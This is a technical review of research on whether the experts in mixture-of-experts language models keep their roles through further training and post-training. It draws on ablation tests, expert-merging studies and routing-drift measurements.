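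### What would count as keeping a role?

A router may keep sending code to the code expert after other experts have learned to do the same job. Removing the code expert and seeing what gets worse directly tests whether the model still depends on it. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) removed experts in this way from Command A+, an open-weight Cohere model that picks 8 of 128 experts per token. Nobody designed its experts for named roles, so the study doesn't show whether such roles survive further training, but a claim that they do needs the same kind of test.

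1. They ran labelled text through the model and found the 16 experts that the router favoured most for each of six categories.
2. They wrote down these six families and their expected roles before removing anything.
3. They blocked the router from choosing one family at a time, let other experts take over, and measured the rise in prediction loss on every category.
4. They compared this with blocking 16 random experts, repeated about ten times.

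A family counted as a module if it met two conditions:

$$\Delta_{\text{own}} > \mu + 2\sigma, \qquad \max_{\text{other}} \Delta \le \tfrac{1}{3}\,\Delta_{\text{own}}$$

Here Δ is the rise in loss, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rise from random removals. A stricter rule also required both conditions to hold at the unfavourable ends of 95% confidence intervals.

| Family removed | Rise on its own text | Threshold from random removals | Largest rise elsewhere | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
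|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Without its Arabic family, the model's perplexity on Arabic rose from 8.2 to 49. There were three passes under the looser rule, but Spanish passed by only 0.002 and code missed by only 0.009, so the count could easily have been two or four.

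The results also depended on the measure. The mathematics family looked selective when measured by prediction loss, but removing it lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. These samples had only 25 and 80 questions. Removing the code family had no visible effect on results for 60 programming problems, but it raised the loss on the text of such problems by 1.29.

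Two features of the study probably make modules harder to find, or at least leave its sensitivity in doubt. First, the families appear to be lists of 16 expert numbers that apply in every layer. Expert numbers don't carry over between layers, so a list may mix real specialists with unrelated experts. Second, the reported result of the check on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier work had found distinct language and task experts, compares only which experts the router used. It doesn't show that the removal test would detect a module.

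Abilities may also be localized in units smaller than a whole expert. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) disabled the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for a task, across six models and 46 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. So a model can have separable abilities even when no group of experts corresponds to them.

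Showing that a role survived would require running the removal test on the same experts before and after the further training. Suppose that removing a code expert raises the loss on code by 1.2 and on mathematics by 0.2 before instruction tuning, but by 0.5 and 0.3 afterward. The expert would now fail the one-third rule, even if the router still sent it as much code as before.

### Merging domain models and training them together

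In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of the dense model Llama-2 7B. They trained one on 201 billion tokens of mathematical text, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. In each layer, the feed-forward blocks of the three copies and the original model became the four experts. They averaged all other parameters, added a new router that picks two experts per token, and trained the merged model on 80 billion tokens from all the sources.

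The copies had clearly diverged before the merge. The table gives scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and two sets of factual questions.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.7 | 12.8 | 16.4 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics copy | 39.5 | 25.0 | 14.4 | 37.1 |
| Code copy | 12.0 | 31.7 | 11.5 | 29.9 |
| Wikipedia copy | 11.7 | 11.0 | 21.8 | 57.2 |

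Even before further training, a name like "Wikipedia expert" describes an expert's training data better than its abilities. Training on mathematics nearly doubled the programming score, and the copy trained on Wikipedia did slightly worse on TriviaQA than the model it was copied from.

These scores were also measured on complete models, each with its own attention layers. The merge averages those layers, assuming they are less specialized than the feed-forward blocks. If part of the mathematics copy's skill lies in its attention layers, averaging alters that part, so the mathematics expert's role can change before joint training begins.

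In joint training, nothing requires the router to send mathematics to the mathematics expert, and a load-balancing loss pushes it to use all four experts equally. Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that the merged model did much better than Llama-2 in mathematics and code while avoiding the specialists' losses in other areas. The specialist knowledge therefore survived, but this result doesn't show where in the model it is. They weren't aiming to preserve roles, and even tried a version that splits up the domain models and gives each expert a piece of every domain model.

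DivMoE makes each token use experts from two different domain groups. To build it, Lou and colleagues trained each specialist on 10 billion tokens, then trained the merged model on 500 billion tokens at a peak learning rate ten times higher. They report scores for the dense base model, the specialists and the final merged model, so readers can calculate how much of each specialist's gain remained.

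| Test | Dense base | Matching specialist | Merged model after joint training | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 65.8 | 76.2 | 68.5 | 26% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 38.4 | 48.5 | 40.5 | 21% |
| HumanEval (code) | 46.5 | 57.8 | 49.0 | 22% |
| MBPP (code) | 54.8 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 40% |
| GPQA (science) | 26.5 | 31.8 | 28.0 | 28% |
| COPA (commonsense) | 76.0 | 80.5 | 78.0 | 44% |

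The merged model still has a higher average score over 15 benchmarks than the best specialist (55.6 against 51.6), but it lost most of the specialists' distinctive strengths.

Joint training may not explain all of this. The two halves of each specialist's feed-forward block belong to the same domain group, and the router can pick only one of them, so no token can pass through the whole mathematics block. The halves contain different neurons and their outputs add up to the block's output, which casts doubt on Lou and colleagues' argument that the halves do similar things and using both would be redundant.

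The training curves support this suspicion. Average accuracy was only 23.0% immediately after the merge, far below that of any specialist, and rose again during joint training. The "mathematics experts" may therefore have learned much of their final ability after the merge.

Starting from domain specialists seems to matter less than the routing rule. Experts cut from a single dense model averaged 51.1. Experts built from four specialists averaged 52.5 without the rule and 55.6 with it. These figures should be treated with some caution because the paper reports the same model's HumanEval score as 49.0 in one comparison and 25.6 in another.

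After joint training, routing partly follows the intended pattern, with mathematics problems using the mathematics experts more and programming problems using the code experts more. The routing rule guarantees that tokens use experts from two domain groups however long training continues, but not that an expert still computes anything specific to its domain. Lou and colleagues didn't test this by removing experts. They also fine-tuned a larger DivMoE model on instructions, but report only benchmark scores for that stage.

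### Training experts apart and then leaving them alone

*FlexOlmo* (2025) avoids joint training to allow flexible control over data. It keeps the original model as one expert, freezes the layers that all experts share, and trains only the feed-forward block of each new expert. Without joint training after the merge, nothing overwrites the experts.

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to post-training. They started with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained one expert each for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. They trained each expert alongside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward blocks, called the anchor. The mathematics and code experts had further pretraining on domain text, as well as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, while the tool-use and safety experts had only instruction tuning.

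They then merged the four experts and the anchor, averaged any shared layers that had diverged, and trained only the router, using 5% of the instruction data.

| Skill | Original model | Matching expert with the anchor | All five merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 |

Almost nothing was lost, unlike in DivMoE. The two merges differ in many ways, but the obvious reason is that the experts' parameters never changed after this merge.

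Morrison and colleagues also added the experts one at a time, which is like a removal test in reverse. The mathematics expert, added first, raised mathematics scores by 34.3 points and safety scores by 18.2, so it would fail the one-third condition. The safety gain probably came from the general instructions mixed into the expert's training, because an expert tuned on mathematics alone did worse on safety than the original model.

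The next three additions were more selective. The code expert raised the code score by 27.9 points, the tool-use expert raised tool use by 25.9, and the safety expert raised safety by 19.1. The largest side effect was a 4.9-point fall in chat from adding the code expert. That is well below a third of the intended effect, so these three would meet the condition that most families in Command A+ failed under the stricter rule. The comparison is loose, because each addition also changed the router and the averaged layers, and there was no random expert as a control.

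Replacing the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning raised the merged model's code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category moved by more than 1.9 points.

### A working expert that the router can't find

In these main results, all five experts process every token. The router sets their gate weights but doesn't select among them, so the assignment of tokens to experts can't change. It could change when Morrison and colleagues trained the router to use fewer experts.

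| Active experts | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 31.6 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 44.5 | 91.9 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 42.2 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

With two of its five experts active, the merged model scored only 23.4. The anchor and the mathematics expert had scored 55.8 as a pair, so two experts are enough if they are the right ones. Most likely, the router often failed to choose the mathematics expert for mathematical text. Averaging the shared layers can't be the main cause, because the version with all five experts active also uses averaged layers and does fine.

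In this case, the expert kept its function, but the router never reliably sent it the inputs its name implies. Even an auditor who knew exactly what each expert could do would learn little from which two experts the router picked.

### Protecting the modules competes with learning

Freezing the shared layers keeps separately trained experts compatible, but it also limits what they can learn. For example, tool use requires new special tokens to mark function calls. With the shared layers frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, only slightly above the 19.6 scored by a model with no tool training. When Morrison and colleagues unfroze the embedding and output layers, the expert scored 46.4.

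Reinforcement learning needed even more freedom. With the shared layers frozen, the reward on mathematics problems stayed flat throughout training. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mainly adds knowledge, which feed-forward blocks can store, while post-training has to change broader behaviour, including where attention looks. They therefore unfreeze more at each stage:

- Further pretraining changes only the expert and leaves all shared layers frozen.
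- Instruction tuning also changes the input and output layers.
- Reinforcement learning changes everything except the anchor's feed-forward blocks.

The drawback is that the shared layers of different experts drift apart and have to be averaged at the end. Averaging works here because the layers haven't drifted far. When Morrison and colleagues instead averaged whole dense models that had been further pretrained on different subjects, the merged model scored only 6.5 overall, against 31.3 for the original model.

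This compromise also makes the experts' names less accurate. Some of what the mathematics model learned through reinforcement learning went into attention layers, which all the experts now share, so the feed-forward block called "mathematics" contains only part of that skill.

An expert instruction-tuned only on mathematics scored lower on mathematics (33.6) than one that also trained on general instructions (41.9). For code, tuning on code alone gave a slightly higher score (50.0 against 49.3), but it lowered the model's chat score by more than 13 points.

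### Roles from a small labelled start

Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners is a harder test of whether experts keep their roles, because its long last stage trains the whole model without the labels used to assign the language, logic, social and world-knowledge roles.

There is good evidence that the experts perform their named roles in the resulting model. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that removing an expert substantially lowers scores on benchmarks that need its domain. They can also steer the model's behaviour by sending tokens to a chosen expert, for example to favour social over logical reasoning. Both results are causal evidence, which routing percentages can't provide.

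They also borrowed tests from neuroscience called localizers, which identify units that respond more strongly to one kind of task than to a matched alternative. The language test picked out units in the language expert, and a test for demanding reasoning mainly picked out units in the logic expert. The test for understanding other minds found no units in the social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the small set of test items, which is possible, but the test doesn't confirm that the social expert has the role it was named for.

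AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing the least relevant expert, such as the social one for mathematics, improved benchmark scores further, but some of this gain may come from how they selected the scores. For two groups of tasks, they report the highest score obtained with either one expert or none removed, which can't be lower than the full model's score.

If the removal results come from the fully trained model, as the benchmark comparisons suggest, they show that experts can still have their intended roles after long training without labels. They don't show how much stronger the roles were before, which could be measured by running the same removals at the end of the router-training stage and again after the final stage. Further experiments could test whether these experts keep their roles better because each is a copy of a whole layer, including attention, whereas the separately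 trained experts above had to share attention.

### Roles from a loss

A builder can also put the intended role straight into the training objective. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, add a task-routing loss,

$$L_{\text{router}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x=1}^{n} \log p_{x,\,e_x}$$

where n is the number of tokens, e_x is the expert that the builders assigned to token x's task, and p is the router's probability for that expert. If the router gives the right expert a probability of 0.25, the loss for that token is 1.39. At 0.9 it is only 0.11.

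Nandakumar and colleagues first prove that a one-layer MoE model can keep simple factual tasks entirely separate by giving each its own expert. In their construction, an expert needs at most L|T| + N neurons, where L is the maximum length of a sentence pattern, |T| is the number of patterns for the task, and N is an upper limit on the number of facts in the task. For a task with five patterns of up to 20 tokens and fewer than 200 facts, the expert would need at most 300 neurons. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training will find it.

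Experiments with one-layer models suggest that ordinary training doesn't send each task mainly to one expert. The models were trained on sentences about facts from a public database. In an example with 20 tasks and seven experts, training with prediction loss spread the tasks diffusely over the experts, with or without a load-balancing loss. With a task-routing loss, each task went mainly to one expert.

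This is close to guaranteed, since the loss rewards that pattern. It is more informative that accuracy was about the same under all three objectives. How tidily the experts divide the tasks evidently has little effect on the prediction loss in this setting. If builders dropped the task-routing loss and kept training, the prediction loss alone would therefore do little to preserve the roles, and adding a load-balancing loss might be enough to break them up. Nandakumar and colleagues didn't continue training without their loss, so this remains a guess.

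### Roles from document pools

EMO restricts each document to a pool of experts but doesn't assign themes to the pools, so its groups of experts have no names until someone examines the finished model. The router chooses the pool by averaging its routing probabilities over the whole document. The pool's size varies randomly between documents because models always trained with 32 experts performed badly with other numbers of experts.

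Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of EMO on a trillion tokens and compared it with a standard MoE model. To test whether the groups of experts work on their own, they kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and deleted the rest. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 point of accuracy and the standard model lost about 10. The test is useful for showing which experts a subject can do without, but it doesn't show whether the remaining experts serve only that subject.

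They then fine-tuned the reduced models. The next table shows EMO's scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Each MMLU subject gets its own set of experts.

| Experts kept | MMLU before tuning | MMLU after | GSM8K before tuning | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 6.9 | 23.3 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 40.1 | 12.2 | 28.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 41.7 | 11.7 | 27.5 |
| All 128 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 12.0 | 27.8 |

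Wang and colleagues chose 16 of a model's 128 experts, deleted the others, and then fine-tuned the smaller model on school mathematics. It learned the material as well as the full model did. But the experiment can't show whether the full model's expert groups would survive fine-tuning, because the router could only send tokens to the experts that remained. A better test would fine-tune the full model and then check whether the experts selected beforehand are still enough on their own.

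Putting one tuned group of 32 experts back into the full model improved the model, but it still performed worse than the tuned group alone. Presumably the router still sent some tokens to experts outside the group, which had learned nothing new.

Wang and colleagues also took a standard MoE model trained on a trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more using the document pools. With 32 experts, this model lost 3.5 points on MMLU, compared with 1.4 for the model that had used pools from the start. So about 5% more training gave an ordinary model much of EMO's modularity. A similar amount of training without the pools might undo that modularity, although nobody has shown that it does.

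Wang and colleagues suggest that products for children could switch off the expert groups that handle gambling or adult content. They also suggest flagging a mathematics answer that relies on creative-writing experts. Both uses would depend on a record of what each group does, made at one checkpoint, and a customer's fine-tuning could make that record wrong.

### What each design has shown

The table separates evidence about routing from evidence about function, and the last column gives the test that would fill the largest gap.

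| Design | Later training | Measured loss of ability | Evidence about the roles | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues: merged domain models | 80 billion tokens, all experts together | No figure for each expert | Benchmark scores of the merged model | Remove each expert before and after joint training |
| Lou and colleagues: merged domain models with a routing rule | 500 billion tokens together, then instruction tuning for a larger version | 56% to 79% of the specialists' gains in the table above, some of it probably due to the merge | Routing favours the matching experts after joint training; no removal test | Remove each expert after the merge, after joint training and after tuning |
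| *FlexOlmo*: separate experts, frozen shared layers | None for the experts after merging | Not applicable | The experts' parameters stay fixed | Train the merged model further |
| Morrison and colleagues: separate experts with post-training | Router only | Less than 1 point in each skill | Adding or replacing an expert mainly changes its own skill, although adding the mathematics expert also raised safety; routing is poor with few active experts | Unfreeze the merged experts and repeat the additions |
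| AlKhamissi and colleagues: roles from labelled examples | 939,000 examples without labels | No before-and-after figure | Removing an expert harms its own domain; the social expert fails one test | Repeat the removals before the final stage |
| Nandakumar and colleagues: task-routing loss | None | Not measured | Routing matches the tasks while the loss is active | Drop the loss and continue training |
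| Wang and colleagues: document pools | Fine-tuning of selected experts | None on GSM8K with 16 experts | Selected experts work without the rest | Fine-tune the full model, then test the original selection |

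## How much do instruction tuning and later post-training change expert roles?

In the open models compared before and after post-training, supervised fine-tuning changes how much individual experts contribute, sometimes noticeably, and later stages change it very little. Most of this evidence is averaged over many tokens, so it can miss changes in which experts individual tokens are sent to. Larger shifts have appeared when developers trained a model on a language it had seen little of and kept a load-balancing loss on.

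### OLMoE before and after tuning

Muennighoff and colleagues tuned OLMoE-1B-7B on about 608,000 prompts with example answers and then on 60,800 preference pairs, without a load-balancing loss in either stage. To check whether some experts had fallen out of use, they computed this loss on four kinds of text.

| Text | After pretraining | After supervised tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning data | 12.22 | 12.16 |
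| Code from GitHub | 13.85 | 14.85 |
| Wikipedia | 14.48 | 14.24 |
| Web pages (C4) | 9.09 | 9.13 |

If the calculation counts all eight experts chosen for each token, a perfectly even load gives a value of 8. The value for web pages is close to 8 both times. Only the value for GitHub code changed much, rising as the load became less even. About a quarter of the tuning examples taught coding, which may have strengthened the router's preference for certain experts on code.

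In plots of selected layers, each expert's share of the tuning data is about the same after pretraining, supervised tuning and preference tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that routing barely changes because early pretraining largely determines which experts receive which tokens.

The model's abilities changed far more than its expert loads, so monitoring the loads alone would hardly have revealed the change. Its score on GSM8K's school math problems rose from 3.0 to 40.5 after supervised tuning and to 45.5 after preference tuning. On HumanEval's programming problems, its score rose from 22.4 to 51.6 and then to 54.8.

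Muennighoff and colleagues also tuned the model with the balancing loss switched on. After supervised tuning, its average score over seven benchmarks was 52.8 with the loss and 54.0 without it. After preference tuning, the averages were 57.1 and 57.7. These gaps are small, and earlier results were mixed. Zoph and colleagues, who developed ST-MoE, found small gains from keeping the loss during ordinary fine-tuning, while Shen and colleagues found no clear benefit or harm in instruction tuning.

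### What steady loads leave open

Expert loads can show that routing changed, but they can't show that it stayed the same. Let r_e be expert e's share of all assignments before tuning and r′_e its share afterwards. Then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{e} |r'_e - r_e| \;\le\; 1 - \text{overlap}$$

The left side is the share of the load that moved between experts, and the right side is the average share of each token's experts that changed. If 3% of the load moved, anywhere from 3% to 100% of expert choices could have changed.

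The load-balancing value is even less informative, because it combines all the loads into one number and also depends on the router's probabilities. It could in principle have risen on GitHub code without any token changing experts, if the router had only given higher probabilities to its busiest experts.

### Expert and neuron rankings

Zhou and colleagues looked at experts' contributions as well as their loads. They applied their importance scores to the released post-training checkpoints of a newer OLMoE version and of Instella-MoE. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes Instella-MoE as an open model with 16 billion parameters. Its router picks six of 64 experts per token, and two further experts process every token.

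The table gives the median rank correlations between successive checkpoints, for experts and for neurons.

| Training step | OLMoE experts | OLMoE neurons | Instella experts | Instella neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to supervised tuning | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.915 | 0.853 |
| Supervised to preference tuning | 0.9983 | 0.9980 | 0.9994 | 0.9987 |
| Preference tuning to final release | 0.9993 | 0.9994 | 0.9993 | 0.9983 |

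Both models have 64 routed experts per layer, so Spearman's formula can convert these correlations into places moved in the ranking. A correlation of 0.989 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) move of about three places, and 0.915 to nearly eight. In each later step, the typical move is about one place or less. Supervised tuning therefore reordered Instella's experts appreciably, while the later stages changed the order very little.

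The median expert correlation between neighbouring OLMoE pretraining checkpoints, which are about 150 billion tokens apart on average, was 0.990. By this measure, supervised tuning changed the ranking about as much as the pretraining between two neighbouring checkpoints. The comparison is rough because the pretraining checkpoints come from an older OLMoE version.

In OLMoE, the mean expert correlation between the pretraining checkpoints at 20 billion and about 5 trillion tokens was only 0.433. Multiplying the typical correlations between neighbouring checkpoints would predict 0.6 to 0.7, so the small changes built up more than independent changes would have. Expert roles evidently have much more time to change during pretraining than during post-training.

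Instella's expert loads changed more than its experts' contributions between the base and supervised models. The mean rank correlation between the two models was 0.788 for the number of tokens each expert received, but 0.908 for summed neuron importance and 0.913 for the size of the experts' weighted outputs. One likely reason is that many of the tokens that switched experts had only small gate weights, so they counted fully towards an expert's load but added little to its contribution.

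Zhou and colleagues also split the changes in neuron importance into shifts between whole experts and shifts among the neurons inside them. At the supervised step in Instella, shifts inside experts made up a median of 57% of the total, the lowest share of any step between its released checkpoints. They made up about 71% in the two later steps, where the changes were tiny and mostly didn't repeat on new text. Changes measured on two separate sets of documents had a correlation of only 0.15 for preference tuning and 0.18 for the final step.

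The separation between domains, which appears early in pretraining, persisted across Instella's six released checkpoints, with the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap in top-ranked neurons staying between 48.1 and 48.9 percentage points. A broad label such as "important for medicine" would therefore have a good chance of remaining accurate through Instella's post-training, but a list of specific neurons would need checking after supervised tuning.

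Zhou and colleagues could have underestimated how much post-training changes routing, because they tested the models on raw documents without the formatting that marks a user's request and the model's reply. Post-training teaches a model how to behave inside that format, so routing could change more there than on raw text.

### How much does this say about reinforcement learning?

The 0.9993 for Instella's final release, "Think", reflects the net effect of two training stages, so it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning leaves expert roles alone. Liu and colleagues first used reinforcement learning focused on following instructions, then multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from several teacher models on text it has written itself. Distillation could have undone some changes that reinforcement learning made, and the released checkpoints don't include one from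 between the two stages.

The near-perfect stability during preference tuning also needs to be interpreted with caution, because Liu and colleagues set up that stage to limit routing drift. In pretraining, they balanced the load mainly by adding a bias to each expert's score and adjusting it after every step, with a weak balancing loss as a backup. For preference tuning, they froze the biases and switched off the loss. If the balancing mechanisms were still running during supervised tuning, they may have contributed to the larger change there.

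The OLMoE loads and the neuron rankings don't show whether reinforcement learning changes which experts the router chooses for individual tokens. Measuring this would require running the same prompts and answers, with their chat formatting, through the preference-tuned checkpoint, a checkpoint saved right after reinforcement learning and the final checkpoint. The overlap in chosen experts between each pair of checkpoints would show how much routing changed at each stage and whether distillation reversed any of the change.

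### Two ways of tuning the same model

Token-level figures do exist for a related question. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, tuned OLMoE-1B-7B twice on the same instruction data. One run used eight experts per token as usual. The other used "elastic" routing, which draws the number of experts at random for each token and layer:

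$$q(r) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(r-8)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad r = 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, \quad \sigma = 1.5$$

Training still uses eight experts on average. Under ordinary tuning, the eighth-ranked expert always runs and the ninth never does. Here they run about 65% and 35% of the time, so experts near the cutoff all get some training signal. At test time, both models use eight experts.

On samples from nine benchmarks, the two tuned models disagreed on the top-ranked expert for 13.62% of tokens, averaged over layers. Only 7.08% of the eight experts selected per token differed, or about 0.57 experts. Elastic tuning mostly reordered experts that the ordinarily tuned model also selected. By comparison, reducing OLMoE's weights to 4-bit precision replaced about 0.53 experts per token.

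These numbers compare two tuned models with each other, not a tuned model with its base, but they do set a minimum for routing drift. The share of experts that differ between two sets of equal size obeys the triangle inequality:

$$d(\text{elastic}, \text{ordinary}) \;\le\; d(\text{elastic}, \text{base}) + d(\text{base}, \text{ordinary})$$

The left side is 7.08%, so at least one of the two runs changed 3.54% or more of the base model's choices on this text. By the same reasoning, at least one changed the top-ranked expert for 6.81% of tokens or more. The true drift could be much larger, because both runs used the same data and may have shifted routing in the same direction.

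Excluding the first and last layers, the routers' probabilities differed most in layers 3 to 7. When Chai and colleagues made only those five layers elastic, the average score was 31.50, compared with 31.41 when every layer was elastic and 30.57 with ordinary tuning.

They also swapped the routers of the two tuned models, leaving everything else in place. The ordinary model improved from 30.57 to 30.86 with the elastic router, while the elastic model fell from 31.41 to 31.29 with the ordinary router. The router alone therefore accounts for between a seventh and a third of the 0.84-point gain, depending on the direction of the swap. Chai and colleagues conclude that the router and experts have to adapt together for the full benefit. That is plausible, but differences this small could easily be noise. The small effect of the swap is at least as interesting, since each model worked about as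 well with a router that had not trained alongside its experts during tuning.

### Larger changes: new languages and long documents

Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, found a case where further training changed routing substantially. They ran matching Hebrew and English texts through Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, two models with 128 routed experts per MoE layer. Using the share p_i of tokens that each expert received, they computed the usage entropy of every layer:

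$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{128} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 7 bits when the router uses all 128 experts equally and 4 bits when it uses only 16 equally. In the last layers of both base models, entropy dropped sharply for Hebrew as the router sent most tokens to a few experts, but it dropped little for English.

Bar Joseph and colleagues then continued pretraining on about 60% Hebrew and 40% English text. This removed most of the concentration in Nemotron and left only a little in Qwen3. Routing also shifted from experts that mainly served one language to experts that served both. An expert labelled "Hebrew" in the base model could therefore have lost that role even though the model had improved at Hebrew.

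Supervised tuning had a weaker effect. In a comparison of three versions of one architecture on Japanese, the base model showed a similar concentration in its deep layers. Continued pretraining on balanced data corrected much of it, while supervised tuning alone changed the deepest layers little. Bar Joseph and colleagues suggest that continued pretraining has more effect because it covers a broader range of text. If so, the amount and variety of data matter more than what the training stage is called.

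The balancing loss complicates this explanation, because it directly rewards even use of the experts. Bar Joseph and colleagues tried three strengths for it:

- At 0.02, the prediction loss spiked early and recovered slowly.
- At 0.002, training went smoothly, so they used this value.
- At zero, assignments stayed closer to those of the base model, and the model adapted less well to the Hebrew data.

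Some of the increase in entropy may therefore come from the balancing loss rather than from better handling of Hebrew. The run without the balancing loss also fits the OLMoE results, where Muennighoff and colleagues tuned without balancing and expert loads barely changed. Leaving the loss out seems to preserve existing expert assignments, which helps if those assignments are good but hurts if they need to change.

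Like other measures of load, usage entropy can miss changes in which tokens go to which experts. But here the loads changed a lot, and by the inequality above, the assignments must have shifted at least as much. The averages are therefore good evidence that many tokens changed experts.

Routing may also change when the new skill is narrow. In *ACC*, Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) tuned the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 10,802 long documents, each combined with a question and assembled from web pages, code files and database tables that AI agents had gathered while solving problems. The model's score on a test of tracking references through long conversations rose from 50.2 to 68.3, and its scores on general tests stayed about the same or improved slightly. They report that attention changed and that expert use became more specialized by task. The attention changes alone could redirect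 tokens, because they alter the hidden states that reach the router.

### Telling router drift from expert drift

When a tuned model gets worse at an old task, the router may be sending tokens to the wrong experts, or the experts may have forgotten how to do the task. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, designed a test to tell these apart. They worked with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a dense model that answers questions about images, and trained it on eight tasks in sequence. Their experts are not full feed-forward blocks but small additions to frozen ones:

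$$h = W_0 x + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i B_i A_i x$$

W_0 holds the original weights, which never change. Each expert consists of two thin matrices, A_i and B_i, and the router sets each expert's gate weight, ω_i. In this formula every expert contributes to every token, so router drift here means a change in gate weights more than in which experts run.

The test has two parts:

1. After each new task, run the test questions from the first task through the model and compare the router's use of the experts with its use right after the first task.
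2. Freeze the experts as they are after the later task, retrain only the router on the first task, and measure accuracy on that task.

The model's use of experts moved further from its original pattern with each new task, which is called router drift. Retraining the router didn't restore the original accuracy, so the experts themselves had also changed.

The second part is valuable because it tests what the experts can still do under the most favorable conditions. A similar test on a pretrained MoE model could show whether a supposed code expert became worse at code during post-training or just stopped receiving it.

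But a model can appear to lose a skill here when only the format of its answers has changed. The first task, ScienceQA, requires answers in capital letters, such as "A", while the second has mostly lower-case answers. After training on the second task, 70.6% of the ScienceQA answers that were right in substance counted as wrong only because the model wrote "a" instead of "A". Accuracy on ScienceQA recovered after the third task, whose labels more often begin with a capital, and fell again after the fifth, which has mostly lower-case answers. With a retrained router, accuracy also dropped most after the second and fifth tasks. Much of the expert drift in this experiment may therefore be a change in how the model formats answers rather than a loss of scientific knowledge.

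### Holding routers and experts in place

The simplest way to protect expert assignments is to freeze the router's matrix during tuning, but they can still drift, as in pretraining, because the router's inputs change. A reference router can help keep the assignments stable, as in the guided image model that kept 73.75% of them through fine-tuning.

Xie and colleagues restrict updates more selectively. Their method, also called SAME, keeps a running covariance matrix C of the hidden states from all tasks so far, which shows how much the hidden states vary in each direction. SAME uses C in three ways.

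SAME allows router updates ΔW that lie only in directions old inputs hardly use, because ΔW x ≈ 0 for those inputs and their router scores barely change. It scales down updates in the directions that inputs do use, multiplying each by the direction's singular value (its strength in C) divided by a running average of that value and the stronger ones. If the three largest singular values are 4, 2 and 1, and the average covers all of them, the factors are 1, 0.67 and 0.43. The strongest direction therefore gets no protection, even though it probably matters to many old inputs.

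**Expert updates.** SAME multiplies each expert's gradient by the inverse of C from the earlier tasks:

$$\Delta W_i = -\eta\, \nabla_{W_i}\mathcal{L}\; C^{-1}$$

A direction with 100 times the variance gets an update 100 times smaller, apart from a small correction for numerical stability. This limits how much the expert's output changes on the kinds of input it used to receive.

While training on a task, SAME tracks how much the task uses each expert. It freezes experts that this task uses little but earlier tasks relied on, then makes them trainable again for later tasks. Freezing them saved an average of 32 minutes of training time per task.

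The next table shows what each part added on the eight-task sequence, starting from MoELoRA, which has the same kind of experts but no protection against drift. All scores are from the end of the sequence.

| Version | ScienceQA (first task) | OCR-VQA (last task) | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoELoRA | 62.02 | 65.75 | 50.58 |
| With router protection | 71.44 | 62.64 | 61.32 |
| With expert protection too | 80.29 | 63.19 | 65.89 |
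| With temporary freezing too | 78.35 | 63.59 | 66.82 |

Protecting the router appears to bring the largest gain, 10.7 points, but the MoELoRA row repeats scores from that method's original paper, so differences in training set-up may explain some of the gap. In the later rows, which compare Xie and colleagues' own runs, protecting the experts added 4.6 points to the average and 8.9 to ScienceQA, so steady routing alone was not enough to preserve the old tasks.

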